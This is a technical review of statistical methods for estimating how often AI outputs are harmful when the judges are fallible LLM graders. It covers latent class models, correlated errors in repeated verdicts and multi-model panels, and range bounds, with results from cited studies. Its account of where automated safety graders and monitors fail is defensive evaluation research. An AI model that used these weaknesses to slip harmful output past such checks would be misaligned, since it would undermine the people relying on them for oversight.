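Adding more populations doesn't help when the two graders always agree. If a third set of requests had a true rate of 30%, both graders would flag the same 28% of the responses. Perfect graders and a true rate of 28% would explain those verdicts just as well. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, makes the general point that when two experts agree completely, their answers alone can't rule out any evaluation of them.

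Correlations of this size are realistic in medicine. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, calculated them from studies in which the true status was known. Two tests for toxoplasmosis in pigs had a correlation of 0.33 on infected animals and 0.49 on uninfected ones. For an intestinal worm, the correlation between a stool examination and a blood test was still 0.17 to 0.18, although the tests have so little in common that they should suit Hui and Walter's assumption of independence.

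### Detecting dependence

Researchers who have more than the minimum number of tests can check for dependence between them by comparing the fitted model with the data. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, tested how well this works. They simulated four tests where only the first two had correlated errors, and only in people with the disease. They then took about half a million simulated datasets and fitted each with a model that assumed independence.

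The model overestimated the sensitivities of the two correlated tests by a median of 9.4 percentage points, and in some cases by nearly 40. Its 95% intervals for those sensitivities contained the true value only about 18% of the time. With 5,000 people in each data set, this fell to about 5%, because more data narrowed the intervals around the wrong value. The model also tended to underestimate the prevalence.

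Standard checks of overall fit detected a problem in 65% to 74% of the data sets but rarely identified the correlated pair. The most sensitive check flagged that pair 12% of the time and wrongly flagged the third and fourth tests 65% of the time. One simulated case, in which all four tests had a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, shows why. The correlated pair agreed on 87% of people, while every other pair agreed on 82%. The model matched the higher agreement by adjusting its estimates of accuracy and prevalence. With those estimates, it predicted only 79% agreement between the third and fourth tests, so the mismatch appeared in that pair.

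The results were much better in some cases where the independent tests were also the accurate ones. When the third and fourth tests had sensitivities and specificities of 0.9 and the correlated pair had only 0.6, the estimates were unbiased on average and the checks identified the right pair. This is a reason to include graders that work in different ways, though an evaluator with two very accurate, independent graders would need the method less.

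Knowing how the tests work is a better guide than the fit alone. Asselineau, Paye and colleagues (2018), in *Different latent class models were used and evaluated*, studied five tests for *Campylobacter*, a common cause of food poisoning, in 623 patients. Three of the tests detect the bacterium with antibodies, so they might share errors. All five tests were positive for 41 patients, whereas the model assuming independence predicted 34. A model with one dependence common to all five tests predicted 42, and one with a dependence among the three antibody tests predicted 40. This last model fitted best overall and was the only one the overall checks did not reject, though it passed only narrowly. Two pairs of tests still showed signs of dependence that it hadn't captured.

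The accuracy estimates depend on the model. Under the preferred model, the traditional culture test detected only 82% of infections, and two of the antibody tests had sensitivities and specificities above 97%. Treating culture as a perfect reference made all the other tests look worse.

Albert and Dodd warned in 2004 that, with only a few tests, a good fit may not show which dependence structure is right. In 2008, they showed that verifying the true status of some subjects makes the estimates more robust to a wrong model, according to *Partially-Latent Class Models (pLCM) for Case-Control Studies of Childhood Pneumonia Etiology* (Wu et al., 2014).

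### What prior knowledge can add

Keddie and colleagues recommend allowing for dependence between tests by default, because doing so reduced precision only slightly in their simulations, which used five tests. With fewer tests, it makes the unknowns outnumber the free frequencies. For example, two graders in two populations give six free frequencies, but the two covariances raise the number of unknowns from six to eight.

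A Bayesian analysis can fill the gap with *prior distributions*, which describe how plausible each value of an unknown is before any data are collected. For example, an evaluator might specify that a grader's specificity is probably between 0.90 and 0.99. The result will depend on the priors no matter how many responses the graders read. Flat priors, which treat all values as equally plausible, don't solve the problem, and Okkaoglu and colleagues found their biases using a Bayesian model with flat priors.

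An informative prior can be wrong if it borrows error rates from a different population. *Evaluating Latent Tuberculosis Infection Test Performance Using Latent Class Analysis* studied 505 people in an area where tuberculosis and HIV are common. It used a prior that put the specificity of the skin test between 46% and 73%, while Hui and Walter's 1980 estimate for the Mantoux test was 99.3%. Most of the 505 had received the BCG vaccine, which can cause a positive skin test in people without an infection, so a prior based on the 1980 estimate would have been badly wrong.

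Schoneberg and colleagues compared Bayesian estimates with their own method, which alternates between estimating the error rates and the dependence. Their method did better than the Bayesian estimates when the initial guesses about accuracy were wrong, but worse when the assumed dependence was wrong. An evaluator using language-model graders could easily be wrong about both.

### Trials on classifiers and language models

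Slote and Lee (2024), in *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data*, tried the Hui–Walter method on ordinary machine-learning classifiers, using public data with known answers. One task was to tell malignant breast tumours from benign ones, which Slote and Lee split into two populations by clustering. The other was to predict from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, with women and men as the populations. For each task they trained two classifiers on different columns of the data, so that the classifiers' errors would be independent.

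| Quantity | 95% interval | True value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malignant tumours, population one | 69.3% to 94.7% | 63.5% |
| Malignant tumours, population two | 0.0% to 8.4% | 12.2% |
| High incomes, women | 6.6% to 10.3% | 11.0% |
| High incomes, men | 29.3% to 33.8% | 30.5% |
| False positive rate, first income classifier | 0.0% to 1.5% | 5.8% |
| False positive rate, second income classifier | 0.0% to 2.0% | 9.4% |
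| False negative rate, first income classifier | 35.3% to 42.8% | 55.4% |
| False negative rate, second income classifier | 16.5% to 24.7% | 47.7% |

Only one of the eight intervals contains the true value. The method did better on the tumour classifiers' error rates, where all four intervals contain it. Slote and Lee call the results promising for order-of-magnitude estimates. That is generous for the income task, where the estimated false positive rates were too low by a factor of seven to nine.

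The published figures show that the assumption of equal error rates failed. If the first income classifier's overall false positive rate of 5.8% and false negative rate of 55.4% had applied to women, it would have predicted a high income for about 10% of them. It did so for 5.8%, so its error rates for women must have been different. The two classifiers probably also made some of the same mistakes, because all four estimated error rates were too low, and shared mistakes have that effect. Training the classifiers on different columns can't prevent shared mistakes if some people's incomes are hard to predict from any of the columns.

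No published study appears to have used the Hui–Walter method on jailbreak graders. The closest work applies Dawid and Skene's algorithm to language models on other tasks. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) used the algorithm to combine the verdicts of nine models on four benchmarks. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the combined verdicts were right 70.7% of the time, compared with 72.0% for a majority vote. The paper attributes this shortfall to correlated errors, which make the algorithm misestimate how accurate each model is. On another benchmark, AlphaNLI, the algorithm did slightly better than the majority vote.

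*CARE* (2026) directly models some of the causes of shared errors, such as a common preference for longer answers or a certain style. With 11 to 20 small language models as graders, it combined their scores more accurately than earlier methods, including Dawid and Skene's. The method helps only with causes it can separate from real quality. If all the graders miss the same subtle harm, it can't detect that harm from their scores.

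Even uncertain human labels can provide information that the graders' verdicts lack. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) estimates the sensitivity and specificity of automated graders with a Bayesian model that treats each item's true status as unknown. Human annotations determine the probability that an item is positive, so an item the annotators disagree on counts as partly positive and partly negative. The estimated error rates therefore depend on human judgement rather than on how often the graders agree with one another.

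## Repeated verdicts and grader panels: how much independent evidence they contain

Latent class models need several verdicts on each response. With language models, these are easy to get, because an evaluator can ask one grader ten times or nine graders once each. But in the two studies that measured this most directly, nine or ten verdicts contained only about as much information as one or two independent ones. Extra verdicts therefore make up for a mediocre grader much less than they would if each one added new evidence.

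### One grader asked ten times

Yichi Zhang and Ignacio Martinez of Google studied repeated verdicts in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, first released in October 2025 and since revised. They used VerifyBench, a public set of questions with reference answers, language model responses, and human labels for whether each response matches the reference. They took 150 items from a balanced split, where half of the responses are correct, and 100 from a harder split, where 24% of the sampled responses were correct. Seven open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters judged every item ten times under each of three prompts, one of which left out the reference answer. This produced 52,500 verdicts in 42 settings, one for each combination of model, prompt, and split.

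Here, accepting an answer as correct corresponds to flagging a response as harmful. The false acceptance rate is therefore 1 − Sp, the false rejection rate is 1 − Se, and θ is the share of correct answers.

Suppose a grader judges each answer ten times and accepts wrong answers 20% of the time. If the verdicts on each answer are independent, nearly every wrong answer will receive four or fewer acceptances. At the other extreme, the grader accepts one-fifth of the wrong answers all ten times and never accepts the rest, so nine of the ten verdicts add no information. The *within-item correlation*, written ρ, is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. Zhang and Martinez measured it separately for correct and wrong answers, because otherwise a good grader's tendency to accept correct answers would look like correlation.

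On the balanced split, ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. N verdicts are then worth N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, so ten verdicts were worth between 1.07 and 1.81. The table shows four of the graders under the standard prompt. The figures for 20 and unlimited verdicts are extrapolations:

| Grader | ρ | Worth of 3 verdicts | Worth of 10 | Worth of 20 | Worth of unlimited verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
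| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.503 | 1.50 | 1.81 | 1.89 | 1.99 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.717 | 1.23 | 1.34 | 1.37 | 1.39 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.804 | 1.15 | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.885 | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.13 |

The correlation was not clearly related to a model's size. The graders' ratings of each item's difficulty explained at most 35% of the extra variation, partly because the graders rated almost everything as easy.

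Repetition could help more on other tasks, where verdicts vary more between runs. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), Qwen 3 gave the same judgment in all three runs on only 61.3% of cases from MT-Bench, a test of conversational answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a newer proprietary grader, was steadier. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), it gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 80% of 50 prompts, with random sampling set to zero.

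However, a more consistent grader is not necessarily more accurate. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), Llama 3 8B repeated its rating exactly on 97.3% of responses and Qwen2.5-7B on 92.3%, but Llama's ratings were further from the human ratings than Qwen's.

### How correlation misleads the standard model

The standard latent class model treats repeated verdicts as independent and estimates θ and the error rates from how often the grader accepts each item. If ten verdicts were independent, a grader that accepts 15% of wrong answers would accept a given wrong answer all ten times with a probability of about six in a billion. The model therefore classifies an item with ten acceptances as correct. When the grader just repeats its verdict, the counts cluster at zero and ten, and the model's estimates of both error rates fall towards zero.

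In all 42 settings Zhang and Martinez examined, the model's 95% interval for the false acceptance rate excluded the rate calculated from human labels. The model also underestimated the sum of the two error rates every time, by a median of 31 percentage points. Collecting more verdicts doesn't fix the underestimate. In simulations with a correlation of 0.90 and a true sum of 25%, it was 22.5 points with three verdicts per item and 21.6 points with twenty.

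### Adding the correlation to the model

The *beta-binomial* model that Zhang and Martinez propose allows some responses to be much more likely to fool the grader than others. In the terms of a harm evaluation, it describes the data in three steps:

1. A response is harmful with probability θ.
2. Each response has its own probability of being flagged on any one reading. These probabilities vary around Se for harmful responses and around 1 − Sp for harmless ones, following a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1.
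3. The grader's verdicts on a response are independent draws with that response's probability.

The correlation ρ determines how much the probabilities in the second step vary. If their mean is m, their variance is ρ·m(1 − m). At ρ = 0, all harmless responses are equally likely to be flagged. As ρ approaches 1, the grader flags some of them almost every time and the others almost never.

The model has four unknowns: θ, Se, Sp and ρ. With N verdicts per response, the number of flags can be anything from 0 to N, which gives N free frequencies. Three verdicts are enough if ρ is known. Four would seem to be enough if it isn't, but the equations can have two solutions. Zhang and Martinez give this example:

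| | θ | False flags, 1 − Sp | Missed harm, 1 − Se | ρ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First solution | 50.0% | 15.0% | 10.0% | 0.50 |
| Second solution | 25.1% | 38.3% | 5.3% | 0.71 |

Both rows predict exactly the same shares of responses with zero, one, two, three and four flags, so they could not be told apart even with unlimited responses. A fifth verdict on each response separates them, and Zhang and Martinez prove that five are enough for almost all values of the unknowns. If ρ is exactly 1, no number of verdicts is enough, because all the verdicts on a response are then the same.

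The new model's 95% intervals contained the human-label values much more often:

| Quantity | Split | Standard model | Beta-binomial model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of correct answers | Balanced | 62% | 90% |
| False acceptance rate | Balanced | 0% | 90% |
| False rejection rate | Balanced | 24% | 100% |
| Share of correct answers | Hard | 52% | 90% |
| False acceptance rate | Hard | 0% | 57% |
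| False rejection rate | Hard | 0% | 67% |

Much of the improvement comes from wider intervals. On the balanced split, the average interval for the false acceptance rate was 53 percentage points wide, compared with 4 for the standard model. The wider intervals reflect the uncertainty more accurately, but an evaluator can learn little about the grader from them.

In simulations, the interval for the summed error rate often missed the true value at high correlations, even when the data came from the beta-binomial model itself. With 250 items and ten verdicts each, the interval contained the true value 88% of the time at a correlation of 0.50, 56% at 0.75 and 36% at 0.90. These intervals came from a simpler approximation than the ones in the table, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. But three of the four graders listed earlier had correlations above 0.7, where the data contain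 little information to separate the unknowns.

### When the grader can barely tell the difference

The method also depends on Youden's J. The average error in the estimated share of correct answers grew quickly as J fell:

| J | Settings | Average error, percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Above 0.8 | 10 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 13 | 4.6 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 5 | 12.0 |
| Below 0.2 | 14 | 33.5 |

If a grader flags harmful and harmless responses at nearly the same rate, the two groups produce nearly the same counts, and many different values of θ fit them. If J is negative, the model's estimate moves towards the mirror-image solution, 1 − θ, as in the tuberculosis example. This happened in seven settings, all on the hard split without the reference answer. These settings account for all seven intervals that missed the false rejection rate and seven of the nine on that split that missed the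 false acceptance rate.

An evaluator can't measure J without labels. The four graders in the jailbreak audit had an average J of 0.14 on the filtered responses, which is in the range where this method fails.

Labeling some items makes the estimate more accurate, but if the grader is weak, its repeated verdicts add almost nothing to the labels. Zhang and Martinez simulated 500 items with ten verdicts each and labels for a random 50. At J = 0.20, the typical error in θ was 32 percentage points with the verdicts alone, 6.5 with the labels alone, and 6.4 with both. At J = 0.75, adding the verdicts to the labels reduced the error from 6.8 points to 3.7.

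### Nine graders from seven developers

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (May 2026), Guneet Kohli of Apple tested whether different models make different mistakes. The panel had models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task, MNLI, was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct.

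The effective number of votes comes from the variance of an average. If k graders' errors have the same variance σ² and every pair has correlation φ, the variance of their average is σ²[1 + (k − 1)φ]/k. An average of n independent graders would have variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives

n = k/(1 + (k − 1)φ)

which is the formula for repeated verdicts with graders in place of repetitions. The average correlation over the 36 pairs was 0.391, so nine graders were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9/4.128, or 2.18 votes. However many similar graders joined the panel, the total could not exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

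Kohli also calculated how accurate a majority vote would have been if the graders had erred independently. The calculation used each grader's own error rates, measured separately for items with low, medium and high disagreement among the human labellers:

| Task | Best single grader | Majority of nine | Majority if independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNLI | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| SNLI (the same task, other sentences) | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
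| AlphaNLI (choosing the likelier explanation) | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench (choosing the better response) | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

On MNLI the shortfall is 22 percentage points. All nine graders were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. The graders all gave the same verdict on 319 items and were right on 90.9% of these, compared with 63.1% of the rest. Unanimous verdicts were therefore more reliable, but about one in eleven was wrong, compared with about one in 5,000 expected from independent graders.

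Reweighting the votes closed little of the gap. The Dawid–Skene algorithm did best on AlphaNLI, where it closed only about a tenth of it. Weighting each grader by its accuracy, which requires labels, added 0.2 points on MNLI. The best single grader clearly beat the majority vote on three of the four tasks, but an evaluator without labels wouldn't know which grader that was.

Some of the shared error comes from the answer key, because the human labellers often disagreed. Kohli estimates that ten human labellers would be worth only 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the three language tasks, because they tend to depart from the majority on the same disputed items. Disputed items can't explain all of the shared error, because the nine models were still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed.

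Larger panels gave similar results. Li, Yu and Li (2026) tested 32 models on the three language tasks in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* and found the panel worth 1.97 to 2.23 votes. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels product data for online shops, 21 combinations of model and prompt were together worth about 2.6 votes.

A rough calculation shows how much such a correlation could increase false flags in a harm evaluation. Suppose nine graders each wrongly flag 10% of harmless responses. If their errors are independent, a majority will wrongly flag 0.09% of those responses. If the errors have a correlation of 0.39 and follow the beta-binomial pattern, a majority will wrongly flag 6.9%. In that case, if 1% of all responses are harmful, only about one in eight of the panel's flags would be correct, even if it caught every harmful response.

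### Why different models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models' errors are more alike if the models come from the same developer, share a base architecture or are both accurate. The effect of accuracy is the most awkward for evaluators, because they want the most accurate graders. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers, and found that models' mistakes become more similar as their ability rises.

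Choosing one grader per developer may do little to make the votes more independent. In Kohli's panel, pairs from the same developer averaged a correlation only 0.047 higher than other pairs, and the most correlated pair, at 0.60, came from different developers (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Keeping only the best model from each developer reduced the effective number of votes to 1.93. The developer mattered more in *SynthAVE*, where the correlation was 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them.

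Researchers have suggested causes of correlated errors between models but have not separated the effects of each. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) points to overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and the shared transformer design. It reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These correlations probably overstate the dependence between the models, because an event that surprises everyone makes all the forecasts wrong in the same direction, even if the forecasters have nothing in common.

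Changing the instructions didn't make the graders more independent. Kohli's panel stayed at the equivalent of about 2.2 independent votes when the prompt was reworded or the order of the labels was reversed, and fell to 1.94 when the models were asked to reason step by step. Replacing some of the graders can help. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced up to two strong but redundant members with weaker ones. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and the panels' errors became more diverse, but finding the right replacements required human labels.

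### Modelling the dependence

An alternative is to keep the panel and estimate which graders tend to vote together. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, borrow a model that physicists developed for magnets. Let v_j be 1 if grader j votes yes and 0 if it votes no. Among items with the same true status, the probability of a pattern of votes is proportional to

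exp(Σ h_j·v_j + Σ W_jk·v_j·v_k)

where the second sum runs over pairs of graders. The number h_j describes how readily grader j votes yes, and W_jk how strongly graders j and k tend to vote yes together. The method estimates these numbers, the true rate and the probability that each item is a true yes. Like Dawid and Skene's algorithm, it works without labels.

A three-grader example shows why agreement between pairs of graders matters. Graders 1 and 3 nearly always agree, while grader 2 tends to differ from both. On one item, grader 1 votes no and the other two vote yes. A method that assumes independence gives a 97% probability that the true answer is yes, even when it has each grader's exact error rates. The correct probability is 4%. This combination of votes is rare whichever answer is true, but it is 25 times rarer when the true answer is yes than when it is no.

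Balasubramanian and colleagues tried the method with six graders, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. In the most flexible version, W can differ between true yes and true no items:

| Task | Simple majority | Weighted vote assuming independence | Ising model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does a passage answer the question? | 80% | 82% | 90% |
| Is a comment toxic? | 69% | 72% | 79% |
| Is a summary accurate? | 60% | 61% | 68% |

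These gains are much larger than any Kohli found from reweighting. Kohli argued that no weighting could extract a third independent vote from such a panel, but didn't test this method. The effective number of votes also describes only the variance of an average, and the pattern of agreement can contain further information. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove this with an extreme case. Every grader votes yes half the time whatever the true answer is, but the graders vote alike only when it is yes. The votes of a large panel then reveal the answer almost perfectly, even though a single grader's vote carries no information about it.

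The method needs strong assumptions. It allows for dependence between pairs of graders but not for any further tendency of larger groups to err together, and it assumes that the dependence is the same for all items with the same true status. With K graders, the most flexible version has K(K + 1) + 1 unknowns and 2^K − 1 free frequencies. Three graders give seven frequencies for 13 unknowns, and the two numbers don't match until there are five graders, when both are 31. Matching numbers still don't guarantee a unique solution, as the example with four repeated verdicts showed. The researchers have yet to prove that their approximate fitting procedure finds the right values. They also tuned its settings by hand to get the best performance, which normally requires labels, so the accuracies in the table may be higher than an evaluator without labels would get.

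The model also finds the two groups that best explain the votes, which may not be harmful and harmless responses. If all the graders react to alarming vocabulary, the groups could be alarming and bland responses instead. *CARE*, the method that models shared biases, generally assumes that the strongest pattern common to all graders reflects quality, and suggests using a few human ratings where that is doubtful. On toxic comments, it reached an accuracy of up to 77.8%, compared with 69.1% for a majority vote. When graders chose the safer of two responses, the two versions of CARE scored 73.1% and 69.0%, compared with 69.8% for a majority vote and 54.8% for the Dawid–Skene algorithm.

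### What carries over to jailbreaks

Neither Zhang and Martinez nor Kohli had models grade jailbreaks. Their formulas apply to any set of verdicts, but the correlations they report apply only to the graders and items they tested. The nearest comparable figure comes from Li and colleagues, who found that 32 models judging 1,000 online comments for toxicity provided as much evidence as 1.68 independent votes. *ShallowDefend* (2026) reports moderate positive correlations between graders' verdicts on jailbreak responses. These correlations don't measure shared error, because two graders that made no errors would also always agree.

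The mix of responses also affects the effective number of votes. Suppose nine out of ten responses are plain refusals that every grader judges correctly, and on the tenth each grader errs independently 30% of the time. Over the whole set, the graders' errors have a correlation of 0.28, so nine graders appear to be worth only 2.8 independent votes. Yet their votes on the difficult responses are independent, and taking the majority would cut the error rate on those responses from 30% to 10%. A low effective number of votes therefore doesn't prove that a panel is useless. Kohli's comparison with independent voting is more informative because it accounts for difficulty, at least roughly.

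A panel in current use still makes many errors. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) chose the combination of graders with the best balance of errors among those it tested. That combination misses 16.4% of hazardous responses and flags 37.9% of safe ones, a J of 0.46. The paper warns against treating its unsafe-response rates as precise and instead compares each system with a fixed reference system. This comparison works only if the panel errs at similar rates on both.

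An evaluator can measure how dependent a panel's graders are by having people label a random sample of responses, then calculating the correlation between the graders' errors separately for harmful and harmless responses. Kohli's estimate stabilized after about 200 items, but his graders were wrong on roughly a third of them. A grader with a specificity of 0.99 would make only about two mistakes on 200 harmless responses, too few to show whether other graders make the same mistakes.

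## Three models labelling toxic comments: bounds without independence

Latent class models rely on an assumption about how graders' errors are related to produce a single estimate of the harmful-output rate θ. An evaluator who can't defend any such assumption may still be able to narrow θ to a range, an approach called *partial identification*. Chen and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, apply it to language models used as graders. They show that θ could be anywhere from 0 to 1 given the verdicts alone, and calculate how much the range narrows when the evaluator has outside knowledge about the graders.

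### Why verdicts alone leave every rate possible

Suppose three graders each flag or pass every response. There are eight possible patterns of verdicts, and unlimited data would reveal the share p(u) of responses with each pattern u. Harmful responses produce that pattern with some probability q₁(u) and harmless ones with some probability q₀(u), so

p(u) = θ·q₁(u) + (1 − θ)·q₀(u)

If the errors may depend on one another in any way, q₁ and q₀ can be any two sets of probabilities. If both equal p, the right-hand side becomes θ·p(u) + (1 − θ)·p(u), which is p(u) for every θ. Every rate from 0 to 1 therefore fits the data perfectly.

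In this solution the graders' verdicts depend on something unrelated to harm, such as writing style, and may still agree nearly all the time. Independence would rule that out, because graders that ignored harm and erred independently would agree only by chance. Without independence, collecting more verdicts doesn't help. Chen and Tamer prove that a method whose 95% interval is valid in all these cases must return the whole range from 0 to 1 at least 90% of the time.

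The solution with q₁ = q₀ is still allowed if we add the plausible assumption that harmful responses draw at least as many flags as harmless ones. Requiring strictly more flags hardly helps, since a tiny difference would be enough. The evaluator has to say how large the difference must be. For example, suppose each response gets ten verdicts and the overall average is three flags. If harmful responses average at least four flags and harmless ones at most two, θ must lie between 12.5% and 75%.

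### Minimum sensitivity and specificity

Suppose outside evidence shows that a grader's sensitivity is at least a and its specificity is at least b. Let w be its mean score, which is the flag rate when verdicts are yes or no.

The harmful responses alone contribute at least aθ to the mean score, so w ≥ aθ. This gives the upper limit, w/a. For the lower limit, harmful responses contribute at most θ, because no score exceeds 1, and harmless ones contribute at most (1 − b)(1 − θ). So w ≤ θ + (1 − b)(1 − θ), and rearranging gives

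(w + b − 1)/b ≤ θ ≤ w/a

With w = 0.30, a = 0.80 and b = 0.90, the rate lies between 22% (0.20/0.90) and 37.5% (0.30/0.80). It is 22% if the grader catches every harmful response and wrongly flags a tenth of the harmless ones, and 37.5% if every flag is correct and the grader misses a fifth of the harmful responses. The Rogan–Gladen formula would treat 0.80 and 0.90 as exact values and give 28.6%.

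The derivation involves only one grader, so the range holds however different graders' errors are related. With several graders, each has its own range, and θ must lie in all of them.

When the score can take values between 0 and 1, its distribution can narrow the range further. Chen and Tamer simulated five verdicts per response, using the share of flags as the score, with a true rate of 65% and a = b = 0.70. The mean score alone gave a range of 38.3% to 81.2%. The lower end requires every harmful response to have received five flags, but only 20.7% of all responses did. Using the whole distribution narrowed the range to 47.9% to 78.4%.

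### Unanimity and other patterns

An evaluator may know how often a particular pattern of verdicts is right. Suppose three graders unanimously flag 20% of responses and unanimously pass 60%. If at least 90% of the unanimous flags are right, at least 18% of all responses are harmful. If at least 95% of the unanimous passes are right, at least 57% of all responses are harmless, so θ is at most 43%. The graders disagree on the remaining 20%, which could all be harmful or all be harmless.

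These reliability figures depend on how common harm is, so assuming values for them can partly determine the estimate in advance. For example, Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, assumed that between 60% and 90% of negative test results were correct, and concluded that between 0.1% and 51.7% of people in Illinois had been infected by 6 April 2020. Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, objected that under this assumption the upper limit could never fall below 40%, even if every test came back negative. When he instead assumed a sensitivity between 0.70 and 0.95, the upper limit for the same data fell to 27.9%.

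Assuming that 95% of unanimous passes are right has the same effect, because it keeps the upper limit on θ at 5% or more even if the graders pass everything. An evaluator can avoid this by instead assuming a limit on how often the graders unanimously flag harmless responses or unanimously pass harmful ones. If they unanimously flag 20% of all responses and at most 2% of harmless ones, θ is at least (0.20 − 0.02)/(1 − 0.02), or 18.4%.

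An evaluator could use patterns other than unanimity. If two graders are known to be reliable and the third is poor, flags from both reliable graders are better evidence than flags from one reliable grader and the poor one, but the vote count is two in both cases. Chen and Tamer therefore recommend storing every verdict with the name of the model that gave it. They also warn evaluators to choose the patterns before looking at the main data, or to allow for having searched through many.

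### Three models and 1,000 verified labels

Chen and Tamer tested these limits on data from *Soft-Label Integration for Robust Toxicity Classification* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2024). The items are chatbot responses to risky questions, and "toxic" covers categories based on OpenAI's 2023 usage policy, from malware to unqualified legal advice. A security company had GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 label 28,194 responses, which three trained people also labelled. In one response, a chatbot explained that people reach the dark web through Tor and warned about the risks. A human annotator labelled it toxic, while a language model labelled it harmless because of its cautionary tone.

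For 1,000 of the responses there is also a verified label, and 65.0% of these are toxic. Chen and Tamer used the verified labels to measure each model's sensitivity and specificity, took these as a and b, and calculated the range for θ as if they didn't know the true rate:

| Grader | Flag rate | a | b | Range for θ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 56.2% | 0.795 | 0.871 | 49.7% to 70.7% |
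| GPT-4 Turbo | 48.3% | 0.662 | 0.849 | 39.1% to 73.0% |
| Claude-2 | 27.2% | 0.345 | 0.863 | 15.6% to 78.9% |
| Vote count only | 43.9% (average) | 0.601 | 0.861 | 34.8% to 73.1% |

Keeping the models' identities narrows the range from 38 percentage points to 21. Chen and Tamer also calculated a more cautious range by replacing a and b with lower confidence limits that should all hold at once 95% of the time. This range is 46.8% to 74.4% with identities and 30.8% to 78.8% without.

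The gain comes entirely from GPT-4. Its range lies inside the other two, so using the full pattern of verdicts doesn't narrow it further. In this application, it therefore helps to know which verdicts came from the best grader, but not which models agreed. Unanimous flags alone give a lower limit of only 17%, because although about 92% of the unanimously flagged responses were toxic, the models unanimously flagged only 18.5% of the responses.

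An evaluator with these 1,000 labels wouldn't need the method, because they could use the labels alone to estimate the rate for the same population at 65%, give or take three points. The ranges become useful when a and b come from another source.

### The same verdicts under independence

Chen and Tamer don't report estimates from a model that assumes independence, but their published frequencies are enough to calculate them. The standard latent class model for three tests puts the toxic share at about 51%, with a 95% interval from roughly 46% to 57%. This interval is narrower than any of the ranges in the table, and it excludes the true rate of 65%. The latent class model also puts GPT-4's sensitivity at 97%, when it was 79.5%. All three AI models passed the same 14.2% of the toxic responses, about three times as many as independent errors would produce, and the latent class model counted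 most of these as harmless.

The Hui–Walter method also gave wrong estimates for the two graders that always agree: 16% and 46%, when the true rates were 10% and 60%. Using those graders' real error rates as the minimums (a = 0.70 and b = 0.90) gives ranges of 6.7% to 22.9% and 40.0% to 65.7%, each of which contains the true rate.

Manski and Molinari consider it "misguided" to report precise estimates that rest on poorly justified assumptions, and in these two examples they are clearly right. But a range rests on assumptions too. If Chen and Tamer had assumed that GPT-4 caught at least 90% of toxic responses, the upper limit would have been 62.4%, and the range would also have missed the true rate. The advantage of a range is that readers can see which error rates it assumes and recalculate it with others. With a latent class estimate, it is hard for them to judge how much a given amount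 of dependence would change the result.

### Where the minimums come from

The proof shows that a and b can't be obtained from the verdicts. Shen and colleagues took their limits on a grader's error rates from labelled responses, which an evaluator without trusted labels doesn't have. The remaining sources are labels for another model, labels for a related task, and expert judgement. Manski and Molinari relied on expert opinion and the accuracy of influenza tests.

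Borrowing a minimum sensitivity is safer than borrowing an exact value. In Fiedler's biology test, where one grader's sensitivity was 0.99 on one model and 0.75 on the other, a minimum of 0.70 would have held for both. Using 0.70 instead of 0.99 raises the upper limit by about 40%.

Labels may also cover only some of the situations in which the grader is used. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) divides agents' runs into 48 groups by length, type of task and use of tools, and requires at least five labelled successes and five labelled failures in each group. With 600 labels, only 20.9% of the runs under evaluation fell in groups that met this requirement, and with 4,800 labels, 80.5% did. Without further assumptions, the runs in the remaining groups could all be failures or all be successes, so with 600 labels the range for the overall failure rate could be up to 79 percentage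 points wide.

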